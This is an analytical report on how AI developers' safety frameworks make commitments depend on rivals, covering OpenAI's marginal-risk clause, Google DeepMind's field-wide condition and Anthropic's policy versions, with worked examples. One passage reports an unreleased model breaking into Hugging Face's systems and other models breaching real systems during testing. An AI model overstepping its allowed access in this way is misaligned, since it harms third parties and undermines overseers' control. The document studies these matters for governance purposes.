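# Which rivals count in reciprocal AI safety commitments

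## How a safety promise can depend on rivals

A reciprocal safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer whose requirements depend on what other developers do. A company might promise to keep certain safeguards on its models unless a competitor releases something similar without them, or to delay a powerful model if its competitors delay theirs. These promises are made by frontier developers, the companies and groups that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each promise has a reference class, the set of rivals whose conduct determines what the promise requires. That class may be a handful of leading companies or every capable developer in the world. It may also include outsiders, developers that have not joined the pledge, whose conduct can then change what the pledge requires of its members.

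Several of these promises are part of safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks usually set capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI will not release such a model without strong safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help experts develop dangerous new biological or chemical agents, and OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has worked out what safeguards would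 be enough. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers differ in how their frameworks define thresholds, how often they test, and whether the last resort is a pause or the deletion of the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. A developer has two reasons to make these promises depend on competitors. If it stops alone, it may lose the lead, and the world may not be much safer.

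*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds both reasons into an economic model. Several labs race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner. In the baseline scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that period. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked scenario, so the figures are illustrations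 rather than forecasts. The more useful result is the gap between what one lab and a common rule can achieve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Whether that happens depends on who the others are and how close behind they are.

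### Release clauses and matching clauses

A release clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival is less careful. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A matching clause obliges a developer to meet a standard, or to wait, when its rivals meet that standard. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has catastrophic risk under control, it must match their level of risk reduction, and delay if necessary.

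A release clause requires the developer to meet the full standard from the first day, but may later let it do less. Under a matching clause, the developer starts with a lower requirement that may later rise. Either clause can set a floor, which is the lowest level of safeguards the commitment allows.

Any clause of either type has four parts, whether or not its drafters wrote them all down.

- **Who counts.** A text can list companies by name, or describe them by capability, by country or by membership of some body.
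- **What conduct to compare.** Safeguards are the obvious candidate, but speed and capability are possible too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two competing firms, the leader runs a chosen distance ahead of what is safe and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The rival's safeguards play no part in that rule, only its position.
- **How many rivals must show the conduct.** It can be any one of them, all of them, or some share.
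- **Who decides that they have shown it,** and on what evidence. The developer itself may judge, or an auditor, or a regulator.

A pledge can cover one kind of conduct and leave another free. Gan criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, for this. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not address the pace of development, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

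Alaga and Schuett proposed an early reciprocal scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Frontier developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, the others would pause work on similar models, and nobody would resume until the models met certain safety thresholds. The paper offers four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides when work can resume: each developer for itself under public pressure, the developers together under a contract, a shared auditor, or a regulator.

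Alaga and Schuett had more trouble with membership. They wanted "ideally all" frontier developers to take part, and borrowed a definition of a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or abilities. They suggested working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that could make pausing a condition of membership. But its founders, in July 2023, were only four developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In discussing the purely voluntary version of the scheme, Alaga and Schuett concede that a single developer outside it might be enough to cause severe harm. In 2023 they thought the worry that a pause would let Chinese companies catch up was overblown, because they expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit the supply of chips, and fear of the Communist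 Party to dampen Chinese firms' interest in frontier language models.

### The lowest rival and the highest

The third part of a clause, how many rivals must show the conduct, determines what happens when the reference class grows. Let R be the class and s(j) the safeguard level of each rival j in it. Let s∗ be the standard in the clause, and let m(R) and M(R) be the lowest and highest safeguard levels in the class.

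A release clause that opens when *any* rival in R falls below the standard s∗ opens exactly when m(R) < s∗, where m(R) is the lowest level among those rivals. A matching clause that binds only when *all* rivals meet the standard binds exactly when m(R) ≥ s∗. Expanding R to a larger class R′ cannot raise the lowest level, so m(R′) ≤ m(R). Adding rivals can therefore open a release clause or stop a matching clause from binding, but it cannot close an open release clause or make a matching clause start to bind. It either loosens the developer's duty or leaves it unchanged.

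Counting more rivals has the opposite effect under a best-practice clause, which requires a developer to copy the best safeguard that any rival has in place. The duty depends on M(R), the highest value among those rivals, so adding a rival can raise the duty but never lower it.

A promise to be as careful as everyone else requires only as much care as the least careful rival takes. If the promise is instead to match the most careful rival, counting more rivals can only make it stronger.

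Suppose a developer, Oak, has three rivals, Alder, Birch and Cedar, whose safeguards score 9, 8 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard is 6 and Oak's floor is 3. Another developer, Dogwood, then publishes a capable model with safeguards that score 2. Someone has to decide whether Dogwood counts as a rival under Oak's safety commitment.

| Clause | Value that decides | Oak owes, with three rivals | Oak owes, if Dogwood counts |
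|---|---|---|---|
| Release if any rival is below 6 | Lowest | 6 | 3 |
| Matching if all rivals are at 6 or above | Lowest | 6 | 3 |
| Release only if all rivals are below 6 | Highest | 6 | 6 |
| Copy the best practice of any rival | Highest | 9 | 9 |

If Dogwood had been a very careful newcomer with a score of 10, the values in the first three rows would have stayed the same and the last would have risen to 10.

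When a release clause depends on the share of rivals below a threshold, adding rivals to the count can either open the release or shut it. Suppose it opens when at least half the rivals are below 6. Dogwood is the only one of four below 6, so the release stays shut. Adding two more developers below 6 makes three of six, and the release opens. Adding another at 6 or above makes three of seven, and it shuts again.

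The first two rows of the table are identical, but the two clauses give different results when evidence is missing. If nobody can tell how careful Dogwood is, the release clause does not release Oak, which owes 6, whereas the matching clause does not bind and Oak owes 3. A larger class of rivals also makes it harder to prove that all of them are careful, as the matching clause requires. If Oak can get convincing evidence about a careful rival four times out of five, independently for each, its chance of getting it for all of them is about 51 percent with three careful rivals and 41 percent with four. So a matching clause with a long list of rivals may never bind, even if every one of them behaves well.

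Whether adding members leads to more caution or less also depends on what the lowest value triggers. Coordinated pausing uses "any" too, since one failed test in the group is enough, but the failure makes everyone pause rather than allowing a release. A larger group therefore has more occasions to stop. It also has more developers with a motive to misuse the trigger. Alaga and Schuett worry that a laggard might want a pause to catch up, and that a leader might dishonestly provoke one to hold back its competitors.

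Real safeguards can't be measured on a single scale. One developer may protect its model well against theft but poorly against misuse, so if a clause refers to "comparable" safeguards, someone has to decide how much each kind of protection counts. The arithmetic holds for whatever ranking that person chooses.

### What happens after a clause opens

Dogwood can do more damage if the others have made the same promise. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all have Oak's release clause, Dogwood counts as a rival for each of them, and all four drop to the floor of 3. If Dogwood then improves to 7, the four can still stay at 3, because each has three other rivals below the standard. The fixed floor at least prevents them from going lower. If the clause only required Oak to stay a little above the careless rival, Oak could have dropped to just over 2, and even lower if another developer scored 1.

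The case for counting a developer like Dogwood anyway rests on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk from other available models. If Oak's model refuses to help a would-be attacker, and the attacker gets the same help from Dogwood's, Oak's refusal has protected nobody. This argument is reasonable where the two models are substitutes, but weaker if Dogwood's is less capable or harder to get. It also does not carry over well to loss of control. In Gan's model the catastrophe can begin at any lab, so a danger at Oak adds to the danger at Dogwood rather than replacing it. Small marginal risks can also accumulate, since each of four developers can truthfully say that it adds little to the risk the other three have already created, while the total keeps growing.

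A firm need not do everything a clause permits. Oak, for example, can stay at 6 even after its release clause applies. Anthropic states in its policy that its commitments about competitors do not rule out more caution in other circumstances, and that it would strongly consider a pause even in cases those commitments do not cover.

Firms can also do less than their text requires, or change the text. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee about the company's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the document and had long warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. A policy that its owner can amend has, in effect, an unwritten release clause that doesn't specify which rivals count or set a minimum level of safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that honesty about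 such constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

People seem to react to rivals even when no clause requires it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development partly based on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies, which have boards and lawyers, may behave differently from players in an experiment, but the result is a reason to doubt that a promise is independent of competitors just because it doesn't mention them.

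The wording of a safety framework now has some legal force in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer can lower its safeguards under a release clause and still comply, but without such a clause it would have to amend the framework first.

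## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: one careless rival or a whole field

OpenAI's release clause is a short section headed "Marginal risk" in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on April 15, 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had no such section. OpenAI described the clause in three places that day, with different wording in each. The section itself gives the full terms, the change log at the back of the framework summarizes them in one sentence, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post announcing the new version, states them more loosely.

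| | Framework section | Announcement | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "another frontier AI model developer" | "another frontier AI developer" | "another actor" |
| What the rival does | Develops or releases a system | Releases a system | Releases a system |
| Which system | One with High or Critical capability in a tracked category | A "high-risk" one | One that OpenAI "would assess" as High or Critical |
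| Which safeguards are missing | Any comparable to those OpenAI has committed to | "Comparable" ones | Not mentioned |
| What OpenAI may lower | Its required safeguards "in that capability area" | "Our requirements" | Not mentioned |
| Whom OpenAI must still outdo | "The other AI developer" | Left open | Not mentioned |

The framework section is the policy itself, so its wording should prevail where the three differ. Under that wording, a rival can trigger the clause with a model it never releases. Some of OpenAI's own duties also begin before release. During development, a High model needs security controls and a Critical model needs the full set of safeguards. If only releases counted, a rival that carelessly trained a dangerous model but didn't release it would not change those duties.

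A rival's unreleased models are hard to observe, but their failures sometimes become public. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing. That summer, a competitor with a clause like OpenAI's could have argued that OpenAI was the careless developer.

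The framework is narrower than the announcement on another point. Under it, a rival's careless cybersecurity model can justify weaker cybersecurity safeguards at OpenAI, but not weaker protection against biological weapons.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

One careless rival can be enough to trigger the clause. The framework refers to "another" developer, in the singular. It doesn't require a second developer to behave the same way, and it makes no exception for when other rivals remain careful. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all protect their models well and Dogwood does not, Dogwood alone can trigger Oak's clause.

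OpenAI's framework does not define "frontier". It lists no companies or countries, sets no threshold for computing power, and gives no other test for membership. OpenAI calls its own o1 and o3 frontier models and mentions "a growing number of labs" that produce such models. In practice the test is probably capability, since a developer counts under the clause only if its system reaches High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement.

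Two of those thresholds are tied to fixed dates. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its contribution to AI research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Because these baselines stay fixed while the best models improve, developers well behind the leaders will eventually cross the thresholds. If having a High model is enough to make a developer "frontier", the reference class grows every year even if the text doesn't change. But "frontier" could also mean "near the best models of the day", and then a follower with a High model would not count until it caught up. The change log's "another actor" fits the first, wider reading better.

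On the wider reading, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, would qualify once one of its models reached High without comparable safeguards. The clause does not exclude developers because of where they are based. OpenAI also wrote in a cybersecurity action plan that it did not expect frontier capability in that field to stay with a few leading American labs for long.

A company that publishes open-weight models could qualify on the same terms, and would be the easiest rival to check. OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous capabilities using versions that almost never refuse a request. It cannot get such a version of a model that runs only on a competitor's servers. If the weights are published, OpenAI can train the model not to refuse and run the tests itself.

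An open-weight developer would also struggle to show comparable safeguards. OpenAI lists three kinds of protection against malicious users: a model that resists attempts to extract harmful help, monitoring of how people use it, and restricting access to trusted users. Monitoring and restricted access require the developer to control who runs the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Users can also train the model to stop refusing. The developer could filter dangerous material out of the training data, but if that works well enough, the model may never reach the High threshold.

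Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards outside the release clause. When the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review body, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from "any non-OpenAI deployments" of models past the thresholds. This provision omits the word "frontier" and the clause's conditions. OpenAI does not explain how the baseline should affect the assessment. The group could treat a high baseline risk as a reason for extra care or as a reason to accept weaker safeguards. If it accepts weaker safeguards, OpenAI gets much of what the release clause allows without having to announce the change or keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. That is probably a bigger gap than the missing definition.

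### "High-risk system" and "comparable safeguards"

"High-risk" in the announcement is looser than the framework's categories, which are based on a system's capability before safeguards are applied. A model rated High may carry little risk if its safeguards are excellent. Under the framework, whether a rival's system has the capability is a separate question from whether the rival has safeguarded it.

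No rule requires the rival's model to be at the same capability level as OpenAI's. As written, the clause could let OpenAI lower safeguards on a Critical model in response to a competitor's High cybersecurity model, since both are in the same capability area. OpenAI may only adjust "accordingly", which suggests that its response should be roughly proportionate to the rival's act, and the condition about overall risk should block the worst cases.

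The self-improvement category is hard to apply to rivals for a different reason. A model is High in that category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would have to estimate how much a rival's model helps the rival's own researchers, and most of that effect is invisible from outside.

The standard for "comparable" is what OpenAI has committed to, which is not always clear. For High models, OpenAI commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, calls this wording "super vague" and objects that it doesn't indicate how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI's detailed safeguards are also illustrative, and a developer can choose among them. One company might rely mainly on refusals and another on identity checks, and both might be safe. It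 would make sense to compare how well the safeguards work rather than what kind they are, but that requires test results that competitors seldom share in full.

### Four conditions and a moving floor

Once a rival has done all this, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only under the four conditions listed in the announcement. In the framework, confirming that the event has happened comes first, and the other three are conditions on the response.

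OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, but the two texts differ slightly on what this covers. The framework's test is whether the rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards, while the announcement's is whether "the risk landscape has actually changed". A careless release that nobody uses might meet the first test and fail the second. No outside body has to agree. OpenAI's leadership would decide, with or without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, although the company's board can reverse the decision.

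OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards. It does not have to name the rival, publish its evidence about the rival or give advance notice. Even so, announcing weaker safeguards invites scrutiny from journalists, regulators and customers. Public acknowledgment is also the only condition whose breach an outsider could easily detect.

OpenAI must judge that its own adjustment would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI makes this judgment after the rival has acted, so the baseline includes the risk the rival added. Suppose the yearly chance of severe harm is 1 percent, Dogwood's careless release raises it to 5 percent, and weaker safeguards at Oak would raise it to 5.2 percent. Oak may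 decide that its 0.2-point increase is not meaningful, although the risk is already five times what it was before Dogwood's release. If three other developers do the same, the risk reaches 5.8 percent, and the clause doesn't require any of them to count the earlier increases.

This condition, like the marginal-risk argument behind it, is easier to satisfy for misuse than for loss of control. For loss of control, it should rule out most adjustments.

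OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than those of "the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. The reason given in the text is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The announcement includes only the words "more protective", without naming a rival for comparison, and omits the promise to share information.

The last two conditions together determine the floor. Let s(j) be the safeguard level of the careless rival j, and let t be the lowest level at which OpenAI could still judge that its adjustment adds no meaningful risk. OpenAI must stay above s(j) and may not go below t, so the floor is the higher of the two.

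In the earlier example, Oak's standard is 6 and Dogwood's is 2. If Oak's model is much more capable than Dogwood's, an attacker would gain a lot from access to it, so t might be 5 and Oak could lower its standard only to 5. If the two models are close substitutes, t might be 1, and Oak could go down to just above 2. If Dogwood published its weights with no working safeguards, s(j) would be 0 and Oak could go down to 1. Nothing else in the framework would keep Oak's standard higher. The least careful developer that qualifies can therefore allow OpenAI's requirements to fall a long way, provided that its model is good enough for an attacker to use instead of OpenAI's.

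The floor can also rise again. OpenAI promises to "keep" its safeguards above the rival's, which seems to mean a continuing duty. If Dogwood improved from 2 to 4, Oak would have to move above 4, which a fixed floor would not require. But the framework sets no date for reviewing an adjustment and does not explicitly require a return to the old level once the rival has reformed.

The rule also limits how far several developers could drag each other down. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all had OpenAI's clause and reacted to Dogwood. Each would have to stay above whichever rival it pointed to, so none could fall below 2. But they could all end up just above 2, which may be only slightly better than the race to the bottom that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

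### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a careless rival could raise the baseline risk of severe harm in the world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. In its change log, OpenAI also says it aims to reinforce responsible practices across the industry when another actor releases a dangerous system. The clause might do this because a public adjustment would amount to accusing another developer of carelessness, and developers may want to avoid that accusation. Their incentive would be stronger if OpenAI had to name the company.

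Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the sentence about rivals soon after the new framework came out. The 2025 review is more favorable about this section than about most of the document, calling it good and singling out the promise to stay more protective than the other developer. Its author does not trust OpenAI to keep that promise, but thinks a public promise with supporting information is better than none. The author also suggests that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are.

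A company under competitive pressure with no release clause can quietly interpret "sufficiently minimize" more generously, and outsiders may never know. A release clause lets it loosen its commitment openly instead. But the same review says that OpenAI ignored an earlier promise of independent audits, and that the framework is too weak to constrain the company much anyway. If so, OpenAI would rarely need the clause, because it could still quietly reinterpret the vague wording.

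### Has OpenAI used it?

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause so far. The best evidence is its handling of Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. It also reported that the company's new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

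OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the coming release by the strength of the company's own safeguards. OpenAI did not cite a rival's conduct as a reason to do less, and its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on September 3, acknowledges no adjustment. The clause requires a public acknowledgment, so OpenAI would have broken the clause's terms by relying on it for Astra without saying so.

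But this is a fairly weak test of the clause, because OpenAI may have been ahead of its competitors in this capability and had no careless rival to point to. The temptation to invoke the clause should be greater when a competitor has an equally capable model on the market and OpenAI is losing customers because of its safeguards. The company was already thinking about that situation. Axios quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

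OpenAI may revise or drop the clause. In August it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 wording still applies.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and it has no release clause. Under it, if a model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until the company has added enough protection, whatever other developers have done. The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

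OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and described the older document as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California's Senate Bill 53, and that document has no exception for careless rivals. OpenAI would still have to satisfy it even if it lowered its safeguards under the 2025 clause. It is uncertain how much this requirement adds, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its assessments can draw on market analyses and on experience with other deployed models.

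### The 2018 Charter chose its rival by values

OpenAI's earliest promise about competitors worked differently. In its 2018 Charter, the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.

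Under the Charter, a rival counts only if it is both advanced and careful. A careless rival does not change OpenAI's obligations, however close it gets. The 2025 clause instead covers rivals that have dangerous capabilities and have failed to protect them. Adding developers to the field can only create more occasions for OpenAI to step aside under the Charter and to lower its safeguards under the 2025 clause.

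The two promises do not contradict each other. If Alder were careful and close to general AI while Dogwood was careless and equally close, the Charter would commit OpenAI to helping Alder, and the framework would allow it to relax some of its own safeguards because of Dogwood. But the promises address different worries. The Charter addresses the worry that a race between well-meaning projects would leave too little time for safety, and offers to end that race by having OpenAI join the other side. The 2025 clause deals with a competitor that OpenAI does not want to join and cannot stop.

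Values are harder to assess than capabilities. OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was value-aligned enough to deserve its help, even though the two may have bitter commercial and personal disputes. A company that would rather keep competing can always find some difference in values. The capability thresholds of 2025 at least refer to things people can test.

### Google DeepMind's condition on the whole field

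Google DeepMind considers the field as a whole. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* argues that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly to frontier models with critical capabilities. Google DeepMind's own use of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The quotation comes from version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, which appears to be the version in force. Google DeepMind published the three earlier versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025.

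In the February 2025 version, the company also called these safeguards recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether organizations across the field adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 drops that warning, leaving only a claim about when safeguards work. This makes the framework easier to rely on, because the passage no longer gives the company permission to hold back. Google DeepMind could still use the remaining claim to argue for amending the framework later.

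If Google DeepMind's 2025 condition had required similar protocols from every relevant organization, Dogwood alone could have kept it from being met, just as Dogwood alone can trigger OpenAI's clause. This holds even though the 2025 condition sounds more demanding than OpenAI's, since it concerned the whole field rather than one careless company.

The larger difference is in the steps each company would have had to take next. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless, announce its response and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind attached no comparable steps to its 2025 reservation and set no minimum level of safeguards. Missing evidence about a rival would also have left OpenAI bound by its commitment, but would have left Google DeepMind's condition unproven.

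Google DeepMind's claim that safeguards work "only if" everyone has them is true for some dangers and false for others. It is true when an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. It is false for accidents, because one developer can lower the overall risk even if the others change nothing. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18.5 percent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 15.1 percent. Google DeepMind limits its claim to "certain mitigations", which could exclude those against accidents, but it doesn't identify them in the passage.

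It also does not explain which organizations are "relevant". The preceding sentences concern frontier models that reach critical capabilities, so the word most naturally refers to the developers of such models, wherever they are based. That would include DeepSeek once it had one. But "organizations" is a broader term than "developers". A cloud company that hosts someone else's model also affects how much protection the public gets, as does a small firm that removes the refusals from an open-weight model and republishes it.

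Outsiders have little say in which rivals Google DeepMind counts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review, finds the new version better overall but describes its governance section as thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment. Similar protection from all rivals is a realistic goal if the company counts only the few that have published safety frameworks, but one holdout is enough to prevent it if the count includes everyone able to release or alter a model with critical capabilities.

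## Anthropic: from rogue states to all relevant competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had three different rules about rivals. In September 2023, only an emergency such as a reckless rogue state could justify weaker safeguards. From October 2024, one careless developer was enough to justify them. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started with fewer promises and committed to more if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or if the most advanced of them are all careful. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, appears to be the latest.

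### The emergency exception of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built its first policy around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a model but could not yet safeguard it adequately, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause.

The exception was among the rules for updating the policy. Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, "such as a rogue state", scaling up AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely unless someone intervened. AI also had to be useful in stopping the actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

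Hardly any competitor could have met that description. A company that skimped on safeguards would not be a "clearly bad actor", and losing customers to it would not be an emergency. The purpose also differed from that of OpenAI's 2025 clause, because Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to use AI against the reckless actor. But the rogue state was only an example, so other emergencies might have qualified. Anthropic also set no minimum restrictions that it would keep in an emergency.

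In a footnote elsewhere in the 2023 policy, Anthropic ruled out lowering its safeguards because of ordinary competitors. It assigned safety levels by comparing a model's dangers with a world that had no other advanced AI. It could move a model down a level if, for example, defenses against biological attacks improved, but not because another company had released an equally dangerous language model. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under that rule, a careless release by Dogwood would not have changed Oak's obligations. OpenAI's clause and the next version of Anthropic's policy both allow the comparison with competitors' models that this footnote forbade.

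### One careless actor

In October 2024, six months before OpenAI published its clause, Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a footnote in version 2.0 of its policy. The footnote covers the possibility that "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passes or is about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the U.S. government to regulate. The footnote stayed the same in the March and May 2025 versions.

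A rival no longer had to be malicious or about to cause a catastrophe, and it did not need to have the dangerous model yet. It could be a company, a government laboratory or a group that publishes open-weight models, since Anthropic did not define the "frontier AI ecosystem". Anthropic also measured its threshold for biological and other weapons against the online resources of 2023, so its reference class would grow in the same way as OpenAI's.

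Anthropic asked less of itself than OpenAI later did in its four conditions. In the footnote, Anthropic simply assumed that its own contribution would be small, which is doubtful if its model is much better than the rival's. It again set no minimum level of safeguards. But the footnote was part of the rules on changing the policy, so lowering the safeguards would apparently have required an amendment. The board of directors had to approve any amendment, and Anthropic had to publish it before it took effect.

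The idea of such an escape clause predates the footnote. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, worked on the concept of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the wording METR suggested then. A developer would first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. If it then carried on, it would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's footnote was milder because it let the lobbying come afterward.

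GovAI points out that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many people had understood them differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, acknowledges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy mentioned rivals, but he reads the passage as an emergency exception, which is very different from holding back only if every relevant competitor does the same. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

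Mowshowitz thinks a developer whose commitment depends on others should say so clearly from the start, partly because the others then have more reason to join. This is a fair criticism of the footnote. The condition could undo every other promise in the document, so it belonged in the main text, where competitors and regulators would have seen what Anthropic wanted from them.

### A lower starting point

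Version 3.0, from February 2026, stated the condition explicitly. GovAI explains that this version also changed the starting point for future models from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax to weaker ones that it may have to strengthen.

Suppose a future model needs safeguards rated 8 on the ten-point scale, and Oak's existing protections are rated 3. Under the 2024 footnote, Oak must have safeguards rated 8 until it decides to cite Dogwood's carelessness and amends its policy. The 2026 approach requires only a 3 until Oak has enough evidence about its rivals to raise the requirement.

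Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, whatever its competitors do, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include security measures against theft and classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's commitments on AI that automates research are weaker. It plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its critical development work and better tests of its models' behavior, but these are largely goals from a separate roadmap, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". GovAI considers the unconditional promises fairly modest and suggests some inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's safety goals.

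Karnofsky explains why Anthropic did not want to keep the old starting point. People generally understood the old policy's higher levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models tightly enough to have a similar effect. He might favor such a slowdown if the rest of the industry were sure to do the same, but he does not think that is plausible.

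He also writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. This fits poorly with the policy, in which Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a "collective action problem". The difference matters for the clauses about competitors, because a promise to match them could help if several developers would like to be more careful but are afraid to go first. If they just want to win, or doubt that the danger is serious, the promise will seldom come into play. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was giving his personal views and not the company's official position, but he does not appear to expect much from reciprocity.

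### The "highly capable" threshold

Appendix A of the policy contains the current commitments about competitors. Its two duties to delay concern only "highly capable" models, so the definition of that term determines both which rivals count and when Anthropic's own duties begin. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which it can do in two ways.

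One way is for Anthropic's models to become able to substitute fully for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to do their work for at most $5 billion a year.

The other is by speeding up progress. AI capabilities overall would have to improve at double the normal rate, making two years of progress in one, and it would have to be plausible that much of the increase came from automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

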